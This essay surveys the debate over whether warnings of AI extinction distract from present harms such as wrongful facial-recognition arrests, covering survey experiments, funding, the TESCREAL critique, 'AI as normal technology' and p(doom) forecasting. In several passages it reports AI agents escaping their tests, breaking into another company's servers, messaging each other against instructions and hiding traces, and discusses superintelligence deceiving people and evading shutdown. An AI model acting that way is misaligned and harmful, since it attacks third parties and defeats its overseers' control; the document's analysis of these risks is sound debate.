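The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna begin *The AI Con* (2025) with a meeting in the United States Senate in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone present for their p(doom), and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna contrast these estimates with harm that AI has already done to people. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a facial recognition search had matched his driving licence photo to footage of someone else's theft. Three years later, police there held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours because of the same kind of match. She was eight months pregnant, but the person in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Bender and Hanna also describe apps that schoolchildren use to make fake nude pictures of their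 classmates, and a system called The Gospel, which the Israeli military used to greatly expand its list of possible targets in Gaza.

They call p(doom) a "ruse" that distracts people from seeing the daily harms. They consider the whole framing fantasy and want it discarded, whereas many moderates want regulators to balance the two concerns. The pair made the same case to policymakers in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, writing that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example was the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they thought toothless and too concerned with hypothetical apocalypse. The neglected harms they list in the article include discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by software that manages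 workers, and the traumatic, badly paid work of labelling data.

Some critics make a milder claim about urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that the extinction statement appeared during a pandemic, a war that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and the probable onset of catastrophic climate change. It asked whether AI was equally pressing, and argued that the executives who signed should shut down their data centres at once if they really thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. That is a fair challenge to anyone who held that belief in 2023, but it has less force against a signatory who expected the danger to come from later systems.

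A British House of Lords committee also concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and adds an objection from the global South. It raises the question of whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries decide which fear comes first, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya before language models existed.

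### What extinction headlines do to individual worries

Researchers can test the distraction hypothesis most easily on individuals, by showing them warnings about extinction and measuring whether they then worry less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

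The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through the paid survey site Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

Each participant joined one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

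Participants then judged AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main questions concerned:

- capability, or how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood, or whether the outcome would occur within the next ten years;
- impact, or how significant the outcome would be if it did occur.

Hoes and Gilardi added the questions on likelihood and impact in the second experiment, after realising that their original capability question might mix the two. The third experiment used all three measures. The table gives the average change among people who had read the extinction headlines, with the P value in brackets. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. It has been adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. By convention, researchers look for a value below 0.05.

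| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
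| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, although only the February estimate is statistically solid.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Critics would predict such an effect, since a biased hiring tool might seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published June figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on the impact rating, before any adjustment for multiple tests. A small distraction effect is therefore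 still possible, but one as large as in May looks unlikely.

Participants in every group also rated immediate harms well above existential ones on likelihood and on AI's capability to cause them, but rated the two about equally on potential impact. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the ratings, because a person can think discrimination far more likely than extinction within ten years and still fear extinction more.

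The experiments also show less than their title suggests. Each participant saw one set of headlines and answered straight afterwards, whereas the critics complain about years of repetition. More importantly, participants could rate one risk higher without rating another lower, while a minister with a fixed budget or a senator with limited time has to choose between them. A single exposure to headlines cannot show what happens to budgets or legislative time. Hoes herself said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions,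 funding and expertise.

### The news agenda

Newspapers have limited front-page space, so displacement is more plausible there than in a survey. The concern about displacement is older than the 2023 statement. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing issues. One explained that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. That ease could well explain why an editor chooses a story about a rogue superintelligence over one about a faulty benefits system.

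There is little evidence that editors cover extinction at the expense of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 analysis of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins, and say that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential themes. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, which presents the work of academic ethicists, blames technology leaders for monopolising the global conversation and reporters for inviting them to. The September 2026 review of research on treating AI as human also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental harms less visible. These sources show that extinction gets coverage, or that present harms get too little, but not that one causes the other.

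To show that talk of extinction displaces coverage of present harms, a study would have to distinguish the share of coverage from its amount. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles about AI in one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, with 120 about present harms and 100 about extinction. The share devoted to present harms fell from 60% to 40%, while the number of articles about them doubled. Critics could accurately cite the smaller share and defenders the larger number, but whether displacement occurred depends on how many articles about present harms the newspaper would have run if nobody had mentioned extinction.

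The autumn of 2026 provides a crude test of this view. Warnings of extinction dominated AI news in September, yet the present harms of data centres still became an election issue within two months, as voters rejected them over electricity bills and noise. Data centres are an unusually easy case, though, because people can see the buildings and their own electricity bills. When an automated system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may never find out why, so exposing the harm depends more on journalists.

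Coverage may also matter less than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. If so, such communication has drawn few potential supporters away from campaigns on present harms.

### Money and law

The critics have a clearer case on funding. In a position paper, AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. It also mentions Britain's Alignment Project, which draws on governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropy, and OpenAI's grants for research on superhuman systems. AlgorithmWatch argues that this spending shows how treating superintelligence as inevitable makes controlling it look like the most urgent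 question.

The $336 million is a lot for a young research field, but it does not by itself show that anyone working on present harms lost a grant. A foundation that fears extinction might otherwise have spent the money on pandemic preparedness or malaria rather than on research into facial recognition. Competition for public money is more direct, because ministries often choose between AI projects from a single budget. The two fields also compete for expertise, since a doctoral student who works on alignment for five years is not auditing hiring software during that time, whoever funds the work.

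Britain is probably the best example of an institution choosing one concern over the other. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech, openly setting aside part of the ethics agenda. The new emphasis was on security, including crime and weapons, so the change cannot be attributed simply to talk of extinction. But it fits the critics' concern that governments will treat large, dramatic dangers as the serious part of the subject.

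There is less evidence in law and policy that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Biden's 2023 executive order covered dangerous models as well as discrimination, privacy and workers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI in hiring and some uses of facial recognition, and puts extra duties on makers of the most capable general models. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed the bill that AI safety groups had supported but signed several others on deepfakes. The congressional bills to ban superintelligence went to committee. But in May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, a harm that Bender and Hanna had put near the top of their list.

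Even Schumer's meeting is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was the eighth of nine, and senators devoted other sessions to jobs, elections and privacy. The critics could reply that Congress might have acted on more of these subjects if it had spent no time on doomsday. But company lobbying and disagreement between the parties, among other things, also keep Congress from passing laws.

The campaign against facial recognition has also worked outside Congress. Williams sued Detroit, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people solely because of a facial recognition match.

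When the Zurich study appeared, Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had dropped it over a year earlier. He considered separately whether talk of extinction distracts individuals and whether it distracts the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought events had borne out neither worry. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. He remains sceptical of much of the case for existential risk, so he had no obvious reason to defend it on this point.

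### Whether worries about AI rise together

Many people in AI safety reply that concern about one danger of AI tends to increase concern about the others. Someone who learns that developers cannot fully control their models has reason to distrust those models in a hospital as well as a laboratory. The clear rise in the first Zurich experiment supports this view, although the later results are too uncertain to confirm it.

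Present harms and extinction risk are also connected in practice. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, accepted the danger of extinction and argued that it was no reason to stop talking about present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposed that today's systems could raise the chance of catastrophe without escaping control. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. On this view, work on misinformation is partly work on existential risk. This argument would not satisfy every critic, because it treats present harms as important for what they might lead to, and Williams's arrest was wrong even if it led to no further harm.

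The events of summer 2026 led some writers on the left to combine concerns about extinction and present harms. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounted a "cockroach summer" of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the Hugging Face break-in the clearest warning shot so far. But he used it to argue that people should organise against machines designed to replace human labour. He considers such machines dangerous, and illegitimate without democratic consent (Lovely, in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*). He treats the risk of extinction and the loss of jobs as two reasons to stop the same companies.

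The critics have a good answer to this. A person can worry about ten subjects at once, but a regulator with twenty staff cannot investigate all ten, and may choose those that executives and famous scientists talk about. A remedy for one harm also may not address another. Testing whether an unreleased model tries to escape, for example, would not have prevented the false facial recognition match that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest.

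How much this matters depends on the policy. Compulsory incident reports, outside audits and liability for damage could serve both camps if legislators write them broadly enough to cover both wrongful arrests and rogue AI agents. Alignment research and limits on police use of facial recognition have little in common, so a government with money for only one must choose. Grouping all these policies under "AI risk" hides that choice, and calling every mention of extinction a distraction ignores the policies that could serve both camps.

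### Whether companies gain from sounding powerful

Bender and Hanna argue that talk of doom flatters the people who sell AI, because a product that might end the world must be extraordinary, and its founders can picture themselves as heroes. In January 2026, Bender said that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the related point that in the 2010s companies such as OpenAI took up the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks, and that it later became central to their marketing.

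The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that helps an industry's marketing by accepting its claims about what its product can do, but presents the product as dangerous instead of beneficial. Vice's podcast with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, applied the idea to AI doom, social media and biogenetics. By this standard, an activist who repeats a company's boast about superintelligence as a warning is giving the company free publicity.

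Vinsel's complaint also applies to critics of technology. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, in 2024 he criticised progressive academics who denounce the harms of technology but study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which are not causing those harms. A scholar who predicts that chatbots will soon replace most teachers may be spreading criti-hype as much as someone who predicts extinction. Bender and Hanna mostly avoid this problem, because they argue that the systems work badly and that employers use them anyway to cut pay.

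Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) illustrates the argument with an example. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a system card, a document about a model's training and failures. The card included a story in which the model got a human worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out software, but it did not mention the testers' prompts and interventions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others then retold the story widely. The article notes that companies publish these cards voluntarily and suggests that a frightening one may be the best advertising there is.

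Leaving out the people was a serious omission that made the model look more independent than it was. But a careless safety team would produce the same text, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the story to attract customers. That explanation is also hard to extend to the Hugging Face break-in, where another company's servers were attacked and METR documented what happened.

Even if talk of doom makes AI sound impressive, critics still need to show that this raises investment and that the investment draws attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines these links separately and finds them doubtful. A simpler explanation for the order of events is that ChatGPT's release caused a surge of interest and money, which then led more people to worry about where AI was heading. The article also finds that companies' own communications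 show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It does agree with critics that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation certainly could distract from present harms.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google, pressed that point on 1 October 2026, two days after Trump and the executives signed their voluntary accord. She said technology leaders were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent, and lobbying to police themselves so that existing laws would not make them liable (Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026)). She called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

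The accord supports Gebru's account of self-policing. Amodei's request in November for binding legislation on testing and auditing supports it less, unless the companies end up drafting the rules. Her description of the systems as faulty also fits the events of that summer fairly well. An agent that breaks out of its test and into another company's servers is an unreliable product, and Hugging Face was a real victim. Gebru can treat the episode as an ordinary case for liability law, while Christiano treats it as a small rehearsal for a takeover, but both could agree that OpenAI should be held responsible.

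A month later, Gebru gave a less convincing account of motive. In Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she linked talk of doom to OpenAI's and Anthropic's coming share sales and their hopes for defence contracts. She added that the companies were now using such talk as an excuse not to sell shares. If alarm explains a share sale and its postponement equally well, neither event is much evidence of why the executives raised the alarm, though a firm that needed a dignified reason to wait could be using it as an excuse.

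She also described their hidden message as a promise of utopia if the good guys control AI, and apocalypse if anyone else does. Some founders have justified their companies in roughly this way, but the description does not fit people who want nobody to build superintelligence, such as Yudkowsky, Sanders and the signatories of the 2025 call for a prohibition. A later section considers whether a commercial motive should count against the executives' own warnings.

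### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also object to where the ideas came from. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they named the "TESCREAL bundle" after seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human bodies and minds;
- extropianism, an optimistic and libertarian branch of transhumanism from the 1990s;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform the world beyond recognition;
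- cosmism, which hopes that minds will spread through space and merge with technology;
- rationalism, the internet community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason more accurately;
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good;
- longtermism, the view that the long-run future is a key moral priority.

According to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive for AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was a president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They conclude that its members create systems that harm marginalised people and centralise power, while using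 the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

Longtermism is this thesis's most direct link to present harms. If the future could hold trillions of people, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction may count for more than ending a grave injustice to people alive now. Anyone who applied that reasoning consistently would rank wrongful arrests very low. But a person can reject that reasoning and still fear extinction because it would kill the eight billion people alive today. Jeffries and Bannon, for example, presumably did not get their concern about AI from longtermism.

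The TESCREAL label also covers people who want opposite things. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI's boosters and its doomers to the same bundle of ideologies. That may be sound intellectual history, and it helps explain why so many people who feared AGI went on to found companies to build it. But this shared origin is not a reason to dismiss the fear, since it doesn't show whether those who want to build AGI quickly or those who want to ban it are right. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and describes TESCREAL as a loosely connected group of beliefs. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) is sympathetic to doubts about AGI but warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

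The paper's most useful argument is about safety testing, and it does not depend on the paper's claims about eugenics. Engineers can test a system with a specific application by standard methods, because they know what it is for and what would count as failure. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, nobody can appropriately test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Developers could answer that they test general models on many separate tasks, but passing those tests is weak evidence of how a model will do on tasks nobody thought to include. Christiano and MIRI have a similar worry for different reasons, and a supporter of Sanders's bill could quote Gebru and Torres on this point without accepting any of their historical account.

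## The view that the danger is exaggerated or unproven

Gebru and Torres object mostly to the people and ideas behind talk of extinction. Other sceptics dispute the danger itself, or say nobody has shown that it is real. Some expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. Some doubt that present methods can produce a machine capable of taking over. Many politicians and investors think alarm will do more damage than AI. People often hold these views together, but any one could be right even if the others are wrong.

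### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as a separate and perhaps superintelligent species, which they say both utopian and dystopian forecasts tend to do. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean it will matter little. The name still confused people, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable either.

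They distinguish what AI can do from what people use it for. After a laboratory develops a new ability, somebody has to build a product around it, and customers have to reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that this would be true even of recursive self-improvement. He illustrated the delay with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Altman, under 1% of ChatGPT's free users and under 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. But he also said in August 2025 that those shares rose to 7% and 24% after the release of GPT-5, when OpenAI's software began choosing the model for people, which suggests that a company can remove some of these delays by changing a default.

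Employment has so far fitted the sceptics' account. In 2026 the writer Derek Thompson pointed out that jobs and wages were still rising even for radiologists, who had seemed easy to replace. He cited the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision. One reason may be that AI is not reliable enough. An agent that handles nine in ten insurance claims correctly is of limited use if nobody knows which ones it got wrong. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

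If this is right, people will hand authority to AI gradually and will see many small failures before any system controls enough to threaten everyone. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which a laboratory switches on a superintelligence and humanity loses control of the world within weeks.

However, slow adoption does not protect against harms that do not depend on adoption. Nageswaran's *Do humans know when to stop?* summarises a July 2026 *Financial Times* column in which John Burn-Murdoch made this point. To replace workers, AI must succeed nearly every time at a wide range of tasks, but it may be dangerous even if it succeeds at hacking only half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of breaking into each of ten independent targets has a 99.9% chance of breaking into at least one.

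In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their view of misuse therefore depends instead on the claim that defenders can keep up with attackers if society invests in resilience, for example by repairing vulnerable software, whoever might attack it. They prefer this to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Nuclear non-proliferation worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rival states can match the leading models within months.

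The Hugging Face break-in tested the AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control more directly. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology on 14 September in response, admitted several mistakes: paying too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, being too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimating how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

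Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that the incident was mainly a security failure that known methods of restraining agents would have prevented. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) similarly objects that the word "rogue" treats software as human and obscures other important issues. But if a leading company did not use the known methods, that counts against a theory that relies on institutions to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the companies' response will test their framework.

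They also claim to have correctly predicted continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would show up in weak forms before it could do great harm. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small damage. This is some evidence for their view, but investigators can only describe the agents they caught, so any that hid their traces well would be missing from the record. The incident also has no bearing on how fast hospitals or banks will adopt AI, so the evidence for the economic half of the theory is the same as it was before July.

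### Whether present methods can produce dangerous autonomy

LeCun doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence because they learn mainly by predicting text, which he thinks contains too little information about the physical world. In lectures in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on. He wants systems that learn an internal model of the world and plan by predicting the results of their actions. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French publication Alliancy.

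Marcus has long argued that these systems make things up and fail unexpectedly because they cope poorly with situations unlike their training data. That month he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was artificial general intelligence, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, written in October, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) made a version of the argument that accounts for AI's recent successes. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, reportedly using as many as 10,000 agents. It then released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but denies that they show an ability to invent new concepts. He contrasts two nineteenth-century mathematicians: Niels Abel, who proved that no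 general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher, and Évariste Galois, who then explained why with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Training improves a system's performance on an objective that people supply, and Klainerman asks what objective could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

Klainerman is equally doubtful about recursive self-improvement. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, improved only within a framework that people had designed. Later systems have rewritten parts of their own code. Klainerman compares this to research on the origin of life, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another. He argues that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is radically different from starting a process that keeps itself going.

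The comparison is a fair reason to be cautious about extrapolating from METR's finding, since people at Anthropic were still directing the work that AI had accelerated. But breaking into a power company doesn't require a new theory of physics. And if people supply the new ideas and AI does everything else much faster, capabilities could still advance faster than safety work. Klainerman's argument also draws on his belief that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality, which many scientists would not accept.

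Other sceptics object to how companies report progress. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google had not released the prompt or the code, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. Even so, these sceptics counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

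A better test would be whether agents can do AI research themselves, because the feared acceleration depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *The newsletter at a glance*, list an August 2026 essay that concludes from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. For the underlying paper, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the result applies only to the models of that summer.

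The break-in did little to settle whether language models can reach human-level intelligence. It showed that agents can coordinate an attack nobody ordered without reaching that level, so sceptics can no longer argue that a system is not dangerous because it lacks general intelligence. Marcus never argued this, and he regards AI cyberattacks as a serious danger. LeCun's position is only partly reassuring, because he expects other designs to succeed where language models fail. If he is right, people have more time to prepare, but they will then have to control systems whose workings nobody can yet study.

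### Whether people would notice and step in

Many popular objections don't depend on any technical forecast. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues restated three of them as formal premises and conclusions. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers may want to check their reasoning carefully. They found the distraction argument largely unsupported, as the previous section described. The other two objections are closer to the normal-technology view.

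Proponents of the argument from human frailty claim that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed and poor regulation. They conclude that, because people already have good reasons to reduce those failings, there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and his colleagues agree that better human conduct would prevent many serious risks, but reject the conclusion. They argue that society can work on both, and may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. If a defender replies that every technological disaster involves some human failing, the premise becomes true of every technology and gives no guidance.

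The Hugging Face incident illustrates the argument well, because OpenAI was careless. But a company would only think to watch for messages between agents if somebody had first taken seriously the idea that agents might work together against instructions.

The second objection, which they call the checkpoints argument, is that people would have many opportunities to intervene before a superintelligence could harm them. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised simply not building a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, at least until the whole economy was automated. When Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, was asked in 2016 about AI causing extinction, he replied that people would notice and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI does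 pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

According to the philosophers, the later opportunities to stop a superintelligence are unreliable because it could earn money, deceive people, copy itself to other machines and anticipate an attempt to shut it down. They think the best opportunity comes before anyone builds it, but only if people recognise the danger in time and cooperate. They see the failure of the 2023 pause letter as a bad sign, since much less money was at stake then.

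Their reply to the "off switch" argument is less decisive than it looks. They define superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion, so it is unsurprising that people lose. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system will appear before society has had many chances to respond to weaker ones. The checkpoints argument may well hold for those weaker systems. In July, contrary to Schmidt's confident expectation, OpenAI's staff did not notice what their agents were doing while it was happening, but people were able to stop it once they noticed.

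### The criticism of p(doom)

A sceptic can accept that catastrophe is possible and still object to estimating its probability. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor made a detailed case against governments using such estimates, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one. They do not object to academics or companies making these forecasts.

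They consider three ways of justifying a probability. The most common is to count past cases. For example, an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. No reference class exists for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

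A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size increases, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring rules barely penalise exaggerating rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and a second also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. Their scores differ only on events less likely than that, and only slightly, so luck on all the other questions hides the difference. If the two forecast different sets of events, an observer would need about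 a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better one scored higher under the logarithmic rule. Under the Brier score, which averages squared errors, the observer would need about a trillion.

The problem is less hopeless than those totals suggest. An observer could check only the questions to which a forecaster answered 1%. If none of 300 such events occurred, the forecaster would look suspect, because that would happen only about 5% of the time if the 1% estimates were right. This could reveal a general habit of exaggeration, but not how well anyone judges AI. The missing reference class is therefore the stronger part of the criticism.

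Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to answer high. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom.

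People can then give a number more authority than its origins justify. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers turn back into vague fears. After Hubinger's statement in September 2026, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by the expert's reputation instead of data. She also restated his "within the next decade" as "by 2030", an example of how carelessly people can repeat these estimates.

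### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters answer that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement, but hiding it. A minister who decides against slowing AI has judged the risk too small, or the measure too ineffective, to justify the drawbacks. Writing down a probability lets other people see that judgement and argue with it. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), a direct response to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of such numbers in policy. According to its summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, probabilities also make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress.

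Forecasters can be held accountable on questions that resolve within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and recommend forecasting AI's performance or its economic effects. But if a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be alive to score it.

Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, made a more damaging objection under the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thought policies should also help if it is high. Their claim about the burden of proof does not fully answer him, since Bengio argues from precaution that the burden falls on the companies instead.

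Another reader asked what assumptions about human behavior lie behind the probability. It is hard to define "no precautions", because without human activity there would be no AI and no risk, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Christiano partly deals with this by tying his 50% to the fastest and easiest route, whereas a p(doom) given on its own doesn't specify a route.

Forecasters can also publish their uncertainty. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warns that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.02% has an average estimate of about 10%, which they are sure is wrong. More data may not help much. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*,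 observes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but that this estimate would apply to today's technology, not the technology people fear.

Estimates of AI risk seem least useful as headline figures and most useful when they come with their assumptions and a range, and when a policy would make sense across most of that range. The July incident changed many people's estimates, but there is still no set of comparable cases to base them on, and one contained break-in cannot show how often such events end in disaster.

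### What 241 language models answered

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 models from 33 developers how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access.

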